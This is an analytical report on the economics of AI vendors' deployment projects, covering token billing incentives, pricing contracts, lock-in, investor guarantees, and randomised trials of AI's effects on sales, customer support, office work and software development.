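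However, a vendor can overcharge without finding the longest plausible way to split the text into tokens. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some tokens and checks that the result still looks plausible. On a small Llama model, it overcharged users by up to 11.2% under the loosest limit on unlikely tokens, and by 1.8% and 0.28% under tighter limits. The program worked when the model was set to produce unusually varied text, as people do for creative writing. A system for processing insurance claims would normally use a more predictable setting, which would leave less room to overcharge this way.

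They propose charging by the character. They prove that, among pricing schemes that add up a charge for each piece of text, only those based on the characters alone remove the incentive to misreport. A vendor could keep its average margin by converting its token price at the average number of tokens per character, but it would lose money on some answers, especially in languages other than English. Charging by the character wouldn't stop a vendor from making its model wordier. The research shows that misreporting can be profitable, but gives no evidence that any particular developer does it.

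Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways a vendor could secretly lengthen answers, including a hidden instruction to explain more fully. Each method made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on average.

To detect this from outside, the researchers send each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request that encourages a longer answer. The request makes a normal service write much more, but adds relatively little if the service is already lengthening its answers. In tests on four open models, this method caught 85% of cases on average, with false alarms below 2%. It flagged seven of the 15 commercial services tested.

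Those seven results give clients a reason to check, but they don't prove fraud. A vendor might lengthen answers because it believes users find longer answers more helpful, and the researchers count any undisclosed lengthening as inflation, whatever the motive. Dishonest billing is probably the smaller concern in deployment projects, because a vendor that designs the client's system can raise usage openly by proposing more agents, longer prompts or a stronger model.

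### Fixed fees and payment by outcome

The most profitable design for the vendor depends on the contract. In the table below, r is the price of one agreed result and N is the number of results the vendor bills for.

| Contract | Vendor's profit | How the vendor could gain at the client's expense |
|---|---|---|
| Usage-based | (p − c)q + F − K | Use more tokens than the work needs |
| Fixed fee that includes usage | F − cq − K | Use too few tokens or a weaker model |
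| Fixed fee, from a builder that sells no tokens | F − K | Finish quickly and leave a system that is expensive to run |
| Outcome-based | rN − cq − K | Bill for doubtful results or pick easy cases |

When a fixed fee includes usage, the vendor pays for every token. In the earlier example, removing the checking call would save the vendor $0.08 million a year in computing and cost the client $0.25 million in value. The vendor could also switch to a cheaper model without telling the client. Chen and colleagues cite audits of companies that resell access to models, which found unannounced substitutions and billing errors of as much as 62.8%. Per-seat pricing has a similar effect, since the vendor earns most from employees who have access but rarely use it. A client that pays a fixed fee therefore needs a contract that sets a minimum quality, and needs to keep testing that the vendor meets it.

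A builder that doesn't sell tokens has no reason to use too many or to save them. If the client pays the model developer directly, the builder never sees the bill. The contract could give the builder a reason to save tokens by capping the token cost per case or by giving it a share of any savings.

Outcome-based pricing brings the vendor's interests closer to the client's. The vendor pays for the tokens and earns nothing from failed attempts, so it gains by using the design that produces results most cheaply. This pricing is most common in customer service, where results are frequent and fairly easy to count. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, introduced its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. Sierra, a start-up that also builds customer-service agents, charges for agreed results, such as a resolved conversation or a customer persuaded not to cancel, and usually charges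 nothing when its agent fails.

Salesforce has also moved away from charging for tokens, but not as far. It launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation, and in 2025 added a price of $0.10 for each action an agent takes. Under both prices, clients pay for activity whether or not the agent solves the problem. They still don't pay extra for the agent's hidden reasoning, since a conversation costs the same however many tokens it uses.

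The hard part of pricing by result is agreeing on what counts as one. Intercom counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, and also when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Some of the customers who leave will have given up. If 70 out of 100 customers get a useful answer, 15 leave in frustration and 15 ask for a person, the vendor bills $84.15 for 85 resolutions, and the client pays $1.20 for each customer who was helped. The client could insist that a case doesn't count if the customer returns within a week, but the vendor could reasonably object that some customers return with a new problem.

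Even an accurate count of resolutions can overstate the client's gain. If a confusing invoice prompts 10,000 questions a month, fixing the invoice would help the client more than answering them. A vendor that charges per resolution would lose revenue from that fix, so it has little reason to suggest it. The vendor may also prefer to handle the easy questions and leave the harder ones to the client's staff.

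Errors also make outcome-based pricing hard to extend beyond customer service. *The Headless Firm* argues that for actions such as settling a payment or filing a document with a regulator, the expected cost of a mistake far exceeds the cost of computing. A vendor that accepts responsibility for the result has to include that risk in its price. If it doesn't accept responsibility, the client pays for the outcome and still bears the largest cost of failure.

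A client can also pay for outcomes during the build and for usage afterwards, as in AWS's deployment contracts. The running cost depends on who pays for the tokens after the builders leave and who decides how many the system uses.

### Whether vendors sell engineering to drive usage

*Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, makes the clearest argument that these projects exist mainly to sell model usage. According to the paper, AI developers' deployment units only need to come close to breaking even on their services, because their projects increase sales of inference. An independent consultancy has to make its money from the services, and Activant thinks it can't match these units.

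Activant illustrates this with an engineer who costs $400,000 a year and brings in $5 million a year of model usage. At a margin of 50% to 70%, that usage yields $2.5 million to $3.5 million, which leaves the vendor $2.1 million to $3.1 million after paying the engineer. The vendor would break even on $0.8 million of usage a year at a 50% margin, or about $0.57 million at a 70% margin.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are weak. Activant calls the $5 million hypothetical, and it takes the margins from an article by the software company MindStudio, not from the developers' accounts. Activant is also an investor with its own interests. It recommends that clients and investors favour companies whose systems can run on any model, and it notes that some of its information may come from companies its funds own stakes in.

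The example also attributes all $5 million of usage to the engineer. If the client would have bought $3 million of it anyway, the engineer added only $2 million. That would yield $1.0 million to $1.4 million, which is still more than the salary.

The result is different for a smaller system, such as the hypothetical insurer's from earlier, which reads 40 million tokens a day and writes 5 million. At Fable 5.2's list prices, without discounts, the insurer would pay $520 a day, or about $190,000 a year. A second call to check each summary might raise this to $380,000, still below the break-even point. Without that call, at a 70% margin, the vendor would need about three years of usage to recover one year of an engineer's pay. On Sonnet 5.5, the same work would bring in only about $47,000 a year.

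So the usage from one simple workflow wouldn't repay an engineer quickly. The argument is strongest for large clients with several workflows, or for agents that take many turns on each task. If a vendor counts on usage to pay for its engineers, it has a reason to look for such clients and to prefer building such agents. In the notation used earlier, a vendor that charges less than the building cost has to recover K − F from usage, which takes (K − F)/(p − c) tokens. A vendor that undercharges by $1 million and earns a margin of $6 per million tokens needs about 167 billion tokens.

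Activant explains why a developer might subsidise engineers, but not whether the client loses by it. A client could get expensive engineering cheaply and a system worth far more than its token bill. The developer also takes a risk, since it recovers the subsidy only if the client keeps using the system. The client should want to know how much of the developer's profit on the project depends on usage, and who chose the design.

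### The guaranteed return to OpenAI's investors

The OpenAI Deployment Company may be under additional pressure to produce revenue. In March 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was offering private equity firms a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and early access to new models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lures private equity firms with guaranteed returns in race against Anthropic*. The report relied on people familiar with the matter. When the venture launched in May, Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) repeated the figure, added that the investors' profits are capped, and noted that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention these terms.

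The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* says the guarantee is a 17.5% annual return over five years, with OpenAI covering any shortfall. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* puts this at up to $700 million a year on $4 billion of outside investment. If the return is due each year, OpenAI could owe up to $3.5 billion over the five years, on top of the original investment. If it compounds and is due at the end, investors would be owed about $9 billion, including their original $4 billion.

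Capacity, a trade publication, argues that the guarantee requires substantial recurring revenue from enterprise customers. If the Deployment Company earned nothing for its investors and OpenAI covered the whole $700 million from its profit on model usage, OpenAI would need $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion of additional usage revenue a year at Activant's margins of 50% to 70%. Project fees would probably cover part of the sum. But OpenAI would still have a strong reason to want the projects to generate income soon, whereas some of the benefits to clients may take years to appear.

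The guarantee strengthens OpenAI's interest in the Deployment Company's revenue more than it strengthens the investors' interest. The Next Web reports that the private equity firms agreed to make the companies they own available as a "captive" customer base. But an investor whose return has a guaranteed minimum and a cap gains little from pushing up the Deployment Company's revenue, and still bears most of the loss if one of its own companies wastes money on tokens.

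A guaranteed return isn't standard in these ventures. The Next Web cites earlier reports that Anthropic's deal with private equity firms doesn't include one. If those reports are right, Ode's investors would earn a return only when the company does well, which gives them a greater stake in whether its projects are profitable.

### Lock-in and what limits overuse

Vendors gain from unnecessary usage only if their clients stay. Activant compares two companies. One had its own developer build something on a model's API, and it can replace that API when the contract comes up for renewal. At the other, a vendor's team has spent eighteen months putting custom code into the main workflows. To switch vendors, the second company has to rewrite its instructions for a different model, rebuild connections and retrain staff, and it may need help from the engineers whose employer it wants to leave.

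Suppose switching would cost S and the client expects to use the system for another T years. It gains from leaving only if:

(yearly gain with the new vendor − yearly gain with the current one) × T > S

In the earlier example, the debating agents leave the client $0.50 million a year worse off than the checking call would, or $1.5 million over three years. If a rival offers the better design, the client should switch if doing so costs $1 million but stay if it costs $2 million, although in that case it would have been better off choosing the rival at the start. The client should ask for the right to the code, test cases and instructions before the vendor starts building, when it has the most bargaining power.

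Some connections to a client's systems don't increase lock-in. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Linux Foundation its Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to reach data and tools. Activant thinks this makes it easier for the developers' units to get into a company. It should also make it easier for the client to leave, since a connection built to an open standard can work with a rival's model. Clients can buy Fable 5.2 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, so they can depend on one model without depending on one cloud company.

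Clients can also put pressure on a vendor by threatening to leave, since a vendor that sells a wasteful system risks losing the renewal and any further projects. If the vendor earns $0.60 million a year from the debating agents but has a 70% chance of losing the client after one year, it can expect $0.78 million over two years. The checking call earns it $0.24 million a year, or $0.48 million over two years if the client is certain to renew. On these figures the wasteful design still earns more. An honest vendor that sold the checking call and won a second project of the same size in the second year would earn $0.72 million, and a third project would put it ahead. Vendors that hope to expand across a large company therefore have more reason to avoid wasteful designs than those with a single project to sell.

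Developers visibly compete on price. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than the model before it, and OpenAI set its business rate for GPT-6 Sol at half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that it had trained the model to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. Anthropic advises customers to use its cheapest models for simple tasks and to cache repeated text. Developers that cared only about this month's token sales would do none of this. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to expect that cheaper work will win more customers or lead existing ones to hand over more tasks.

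A client benefits automatically from lower prices only if its system is easy to move. Lower prices also don't fix a design that uses five times as many tokens as it should. To fix that, the client needs someone outside the vendor who can read the usage records and test a simpler version.

Private equity owners could provide that scrutiny, because the resale price of a company usually depends on its profit. If an owner expects to sell a company for ten times its yearly profit, $1 million a year of wasted AI spending takes $10 million off the sale price. An owner with dozens of companies can also compare their token bills for similar work and spot the ones that pay too much, which a single client can't do. But an owner that plans to sell within a few years would care more about savings that show up before the sale than about whether the company can change vendors afterwards.

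## Controlled experiments inside businesses

The best evidence on how often clients gain from AI comes from companies that gave it to some employees or customers and withheld it from others. In most of these experiments, AI improved speed, sales or customer ratings, sometimes by a lot but often by only a few per cent. None of the studies of large companies compared the gain with the cost of building and running the AI, and none examined a project by the deployment units that launched in 2026.

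### Sales at an online retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to judging custom systems by a business result. It analyses seven experiments that a large cross-border online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The retailer's own technical team built an AI system for each of seven workflows. In six experiments, the retailer randomly assigned shoppers to the new system or the old process, and in the seventh it randomly assigned products. Prices and the rest of each workflow stayed the same.

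| Workflow | Sample | Length | Without the new AI | Change with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | 44,614 shoppers | Two months | A message that no help was available | Sales +16.3% |
| Search in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | 1.85 million shoppers | Nine days per language | Basic translation of the query | Sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | 4.77 million shoppers | One week per language | Human-written text, or none | Sales +2.1% |
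| Marketing messages to phones | 13.7 million shoppers | One day | About 2,000 standard messages | Sales +1.6% (could be chance) |
| Titles of Google advertisements | 1.24 million products | Twelve days | Sellers' own titles | Sales −4.5% (could be chance) |
| Contesting disputed payments | About 30,000 shoppers | Two months | Sellers and outsourced staff | Success rate +15% |
| Translation in live support chats | About 200,000 shoppers | One month | Agents writing in English | Satisfaction +5.2% |

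The results for disputed payments and live translation come from the retailer's internal analysts, who didn't report whether chance could explain them.

The chatbot's 16.3% sales increase depends heavily on the comparison group, which got no help because the retailer reserved its human agents for problems after a purchase. The retailer also tested human agents on the same kind of question. Sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot than with human agents, but plausible values range from about 6% lower to 14% higher. Together, these figures imply that human agents alone would have raised sales by about 12%.

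Most of the chatbot's effect therefore came from answering shoppers at all. If a client's staff already answer such questions, the chatbot's main attraction would be its lower cost, which the researchers couldn't measure. A chatbot that passed unresolved questions to people did best, with sales 11.5% above those of human agents alone, although the evidence for that difference is weaker.

The product descriptions also helped most where the retailer had little to start with. In the English-language test, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words, and didn't change detectably for the rest. The results for advertisement titles give some support to the vendors' argument that general models need adapting to each business. The retailer's team hadn't trained the model on advertising, and the model cut popular phrases such as "New Arrival". Advertisements with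 the AI's titles got fewer views and clicks.

These are gains in sales, and profit could differ considerably. The chatbot added $0.27 of sales per shopper over two months, or about $8,000 across everyone who used it in the experiment. If the retailer keeps 20% of each extra sale after paying for the goods, it gains about 5.5 cents per shopper. If each shopper has one conversation in which the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500, that conversation would cost 6 cents at list price on Claude Fable 5.2 and 1.5 cents on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The retailer would then lose about half a cent per shopper with Fable or make about 4 cents with Sonnet, before counting the cost of building the chatbot. Both models are far stronger than anything available in 2023, so a chatbot using either one might also increase sales more.

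Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the systems together would add $4.63 to $5.18 of sales per shopper each year. More than half of this comes from search, where they multiplied a nine-day result by about 40. That assumes the effect lasts all year and that all shoppers gain as much as those using Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the retailer chose because its old translation handled them badly. The researchers also tracked product returns for a year after each purchase and found no increase, so the AI probably didn't lead many shoppers to buy things they regretted.

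By 2025 the retailer had more than 60 AI applications, and daily requests to its AI tools had grown in a year from over 50 million to over a billion. Fang and colleagues consider this consistent with returns that exceed the costs. That may be right, but many companies in this period treated usage as progress. Two of the researchers had worked as consultants for the retailer, and a third was its employee.

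### Customer support

The retailer built its own systems. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies the nearest comparison for a vendor's system at a client, a customer support rollout at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. An outside vendor supplied the AI assistant, which it built by training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, further on support chats, with more weight on those of the best agents. The assistant suggested replies during chats and linked to technical documents, and agents could ignore it.

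The data cover 3 million chats and 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom gained access, mostly between autumn 2020 and the following winter. Access spread slowly because two of the vendor's employees ran all the training sessions, and managers chose who went first. Because the order wasn't random, the researchers used difference-in-differences, with agents who didn't yet have access as the comparison group.

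Before they got the assistant, agents resolved 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Adjusting for differences between individual agents and their experience lowers the assistant's estimated effect on issues resolved per hour from a 24% increase to 15%.

Managers could still have biased this result by picking agents who were about to improve. But the estimated gain was larger when the researchers used the date each agent's team first got access instead of the agent's own date. The client had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. Its results were similar, but it adds little evidence because the researchers had no data on its control group and had to compare the pilot's users with all other agents.

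Resolving 15% more issues an hour means each issue takes about 13% less labour. On average, the share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed. The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and lasted until the data ended. The weakest fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the strongest fifth showed no significant gain and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

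A client could profit from this gain by handling the same chats with fewer paid hours. It might also spend less on replacing staff, because fewer agents left after the rollout. Industry estimates put the cost of losing one American agent at $10,000 to $20,000, though most agents in this study worked in the Philippines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring, so they couldn't say how much the client benefited financially. Because of the vendor's charges, the client capped the number of users. Once it reached the cap, new agents got access only when an existing user left.

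Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, later ran a randomised test with a newer model and found a much smaller gain in speed. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job. Of these, 2,895 had an AI assistant for four weeks from 23 January 2024. The assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

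Agents with access identified the problem 7.9% faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds. Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. After about 38% of chats, customers came back with the same issue within three days, the same rate as before.

Alibaba handled about 400,000 of these chats a day, and its agents worked on an average of 2.7 at once. If every chat became five seconds shorter, the company would save roughly 210 of about 19,000 hours of work a day, or less than two seconds of paid time per chat. At an assumed wage of $5 an hour, that time is worth about a quarter of a cent, which is also the list price of one request to Claude Haiku 4.5 with 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. A company that bought its model from a vendor could easily spend the whole saving on usage charges. Alibaba owns its model and presumably pays less.

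Several differences between the two companies could explain why the American one gained so much more. Its support sessions lasted about 40 minutes, mostly spent on diagnosis, while Alibaba's chats averaged less than eight. Alibaba's agents already had a searchable library of replies, and those with access to the assistant used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that, for agents who took up the assistant, using it in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%. Alibaba also didn't change what agents could offer customers, which may be why just as many customers came back as without the assistant.

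The effect varied widely among agents. Customer ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents who had the lowest ratings before the trial, and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. Customers of the highest-rated agents also came back slightly more often. When these agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly.

The estimate for the lowest-rated agents may be too high, because people who have an unusually bad month tend to do better the next month anyway, and the estimated effect of the AI is as large as the group's entire improvement. The extra repeat contacts among the best agents are harder to explain this way, because the researchers didn't sort agents by repeat contacts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slightly worse quality among the best agents, so a client that gives such a tool to everyone may be paying for usage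 that lowers the quality of its strongest staff's work.

Ni and colleagues also describe a randomised trial that Zhang and Narayandas published in 2026. AI suggestions in online chats sped up replies and improved customers' mood, and less experienced agents again gained more.

### General office and coding tools

Many companies buy general AI tools that need no deployment project. Trials of these tools suggest what a client could gain without paying for custom work.

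The largest office trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months each, between September 2023 and October 2024. About half, chosen at random, got a Copilot licence. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, and the data came from Microsoft's software. It recorded how long people spent on each activity but not what they produced.

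Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from a starting average of 11.7. Those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week. Time in meetings didn't change, even though workers used Copilot there more than anywhere else. Workers finished documents with several contributors about 42 hours sooner, out of an average of 288, but didn't complete noticeably more documents.

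Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change how they handle their own email, but can't shorten meetings unless everyone agrees. The typical participant had only one close colleague with a Copilot licence. Workers whose colleagues had more licences didn't change their habits significantly more, but even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. A company that gave everyone Copilot and reorganised its meetings might therefore benefit more.

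If a licence cost $30 a month, the client would pay a little over $5 for each hour workers saved on email, which is cheap if they use that hour well. They had about 1.4 more hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, but the study can't show whether they did anything valuable with that time.

By the last two months, only about 37% of workers with a licence used Copilot in a given week. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted usage better than industry or the worker's earlier habits. Under per-seat pricing, the firm with the lowest use would have paid as much per worker as the firm with the highest.

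*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers given GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product that suggested code as they typed, completed 26% more tasks. The individual trials gave noisy results, and even the combined estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%.

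The companies designed and ran these trials, and the researchers analysed the data, according to MIT Sloan. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the result, and two of the researchers worked there. Developers can also complete more tasks without doing more useful work, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers didn't measure whether the companies earned or saved more as a result.

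Less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, list several other studies in which weaker or newer workers gained most, including an experiment at a central bank by Marsal and Perkowski. They also describe a trial with 758 consultants at BCG, in which those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Those figures apply to tasks that the AI of 2023 could do well. Consultants with AI did worse than those without it on a task beyond its abilities, though models can now do far more.

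Most of these trials tested models that are now several generations old. Between February and June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested newer coding tools in a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each. They expected AI to make them faster, but they took about 20% longer with it, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer.

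METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to the article *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but the plausible range for both groups included a slowdown.

METR (2026) considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part when it meant doing some work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. If AI helps most with those people and tasks, the trial understates the gain. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that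 said devs were actually slower*). The 20% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to today's coding agents, and the follow-up provides no reliable replacement figure.

Developers who refuse to work without AI clearly think it is useful, but they may be wrong. The developers in METR's original trial also expected AI to help, and it slowed them down. When staff refuse to work without AI, it is also harder for a client to test what it is paying for. If a system handles cases automatically, the client can still keep a group of cases out of the system for comparison. If staff depend on the AI for their own work, comparing two AI tools, such as a custom system and a cheap general assistant, may be more practical. That comparison would show whether the deployment project was worth its price.

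### Short trials, selected firms and the builders' departure

Random assignment gives good reason to believe that AI caused the differences measured during these trials, but a deployment project usually has to keep producing returns for much longer. The hypothetical $3 million system described earlier took more than two years to repay its cost, while the retailer's longest test ran for two months. Alibaba gave its assistant to every agent the day after its four-week trial ended, so it had no comparison group left to measure whether the gain grew or faded.

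The developer trials lasted longer. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier presentation of the results, uses data on developers' behaviour over up to fourteen months. But the companies later gave all their developers access, so the comparison with developers who had no AI covers a shorter period.

It is also hard to know how well the results apply to other companies. The retailer's managers chose workflows that they expected to benefit, which probably makes its results better than average. The Copilot trial's results may be worse than average. Microsoft invited only very large firms, but most of them left out their highest-priority workers because participants had only a 50% chance of getting a licence, according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025). A system that doesn't work well enough to leave the pilot stage is unlikely to get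 a large trial, so published experiments probably miss many of the failures that vendors describe as common.

Evidence on profit comes from much smaller businesses. Cruces and colleagues summarise a field experiment in which Otis and co-authors gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. On average, the adviser had no significant effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained, while those who were struggling lost, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in customer support. This may be because a support agent gets a suggested answer to a specific question, whereas an entrepreneur has to judge which advice is worth following.

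These trials offer little evidence about what happens after a vendor's engineers leave. The retailer and Alibaba built their systems with their own staff. In the American support rollout, the vendor gave each agent only one three-hour training session, and the gains held. This is encouraging for clients who worry about depending on outside engineers, but the vendor still ran and updated the model.

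The vendor's assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. The improvement was larger among agents who had used it longer, and it appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely but not among those who had often ignored them. These estimates are rough because outages were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual.

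Cruces and colleagues tested the same question outside companies, with 1,174 adults in Argentina who solved a business problem online. Those who had used AI did no worse than the others on follow-up questions without it, and the less educated participants did slightly better. But the questions came immediately after the task, and the researchers cite other experiments in which people performed worse after losing access to AI. If employees learn from a system, the client keeps that part of the gain even if it cancels the contract, and the vendor earns no usage revenue from it.

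## Company records of output, productivity and profit

Most of the trials lasted weeks or months, and few measured profit. Companies' own records cover longer periods and more of the business, so they can help show whether heavier AI use leads to more finished work and whether that work becomes profit. In these records, usage grows much faster than output, and there is little reliable evidence about profit. The records are harder to interpret than experiments because companies and employees mostly chose for themselves whether to use AI.

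### Usage logs

ChatGPT Enterprise is the version of OpenAI's chatbot that large organisations buy for their staff. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed its logs from organisations that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2026. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

These organisations' output tokens rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. They rose about fourfold among organisations that already had the product in June 2025, so existing customers accounted for roughly half of the growth. Usage grew faster in early 2026 among both existing and new customers, which suggests a shared cause. The model may have become more useful, or it may have written longer answers to the same questions.

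Among US listed companies, the typical adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the typical non-adopter. Adopters also spent more on research. Over the years, they had spent more per employee on management, sales and administration, which Chatterji and colleagues treat as a rough sign of a company's ability to reorganise its work.

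Staff used the chatbot for many kinds of task, whereas a deployment project usually concentrates on a few workflows. Six months after adoption, more than half of the people active in a given week used it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half for technical digital work. Many also used it for research, planning, legal questions or data analysis. Trainees and other early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their company, while executives sent fewer.

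The companies that used the product most heavily tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee. This doesn't show that AI raised either figure, because successful companies may simply buy more of it. When the researchers compared usage with the previous year's finances, accounting for size and industry, they found no clear link between revenue per employee and how heavily a company used the product. They write that rapid adoption should "not be equated with immediate productivity transformation".

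The logs also exclude usage through the API and applications that companies build themselves. Most usage from custom deployment projects would be of these kinds, so the sevenfold growth is weak evidence of whether clients keep using those systems.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds those changes to the main program.

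*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The average number of pull requests submitted per active developer each month slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI probably caused much of this increase, but exactly how much is unclear. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each developer's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same (a difference-in-differences method). They estimate that by April 2026 a developer's own AI use had raised output to about 1.5 times what it would have been without it. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, perhaps because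 of better models or automated checking, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

Two stricter methods compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet started. They give average increases of just 14% and 18%, either of which could be due to chance. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show whether customers wanted the new features or whether AI had introduced the bugs that were fixed.

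The company didn't limit token use, and its spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same months, so the token cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19.

The company may still have made a good purchase. Suppose a developer costs $15,000 a month and AI raised output by half. Without AI, the developer would have completed about 30 pull requests in April 2026, at roughly $500 each. With AI, the developer completed 44, at about $360 each including tokens. AI would need to raise useful output by only about 6% to cover the token bill. The vendor's revenue per developer can grow twentyfold while the client also gains, provided the extra pull requests are worth nearly as much as the old ones and don't cost too much to check.

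The average also hides large differences between developers. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output over nine months, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Higher output may partly explain heavier AI use, since people who write more code have more chances to use AI. The gain was also much larger in code projects begun since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be due to chance). This matters for deployment projects because vendors' engineers often have to connect AI to a client's oldest systems.

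### Why faster coding produces fewer gains later on

At the same company, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company passed much of this work to AI, whose share of pull requests reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. People also checked less thoroughly, leaving written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%.

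AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developer in the same month. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality probably didn't drop suddenly. But that measure wouldn't capture code that works today and becomes expensive to maintain in two years. AI review also uses tokens, so a vendor can earn money from both writing the code and clearing the resulting review backlog.

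In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced this problem from the first line of code to the finished product. They combined activity data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing code, with records of the AI tools those developers used. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

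The table gives their estimates for developers who use all three generations of tools: software that suggests code as they type, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
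| Releases (new published versions) | 1.3 times |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that its agents increase code commits by 180%, even if releases rise by only 30%. Even a release has no value to a business if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps rose in most of them after mid-2025. But the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may have needed longer to find them.

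These results come mainly from public code and leave out software that companies build for their own use. An internal tool may do better because its intended users already work at the company, or worse if it needs approval from security, legal and several department heads.

The researchers explain the falling gains with a model in which each stage needs both the previous stage's output and human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A while people's effort stays the same. The next stage's output is then multiplied by:

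[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ, which lies between 0 and 1, is how strongly the stage depends on what it receives from the previous one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. If σ is above 1, plenty of code can largely replace human review, while if σ is close to 0, the stage needs code and review in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

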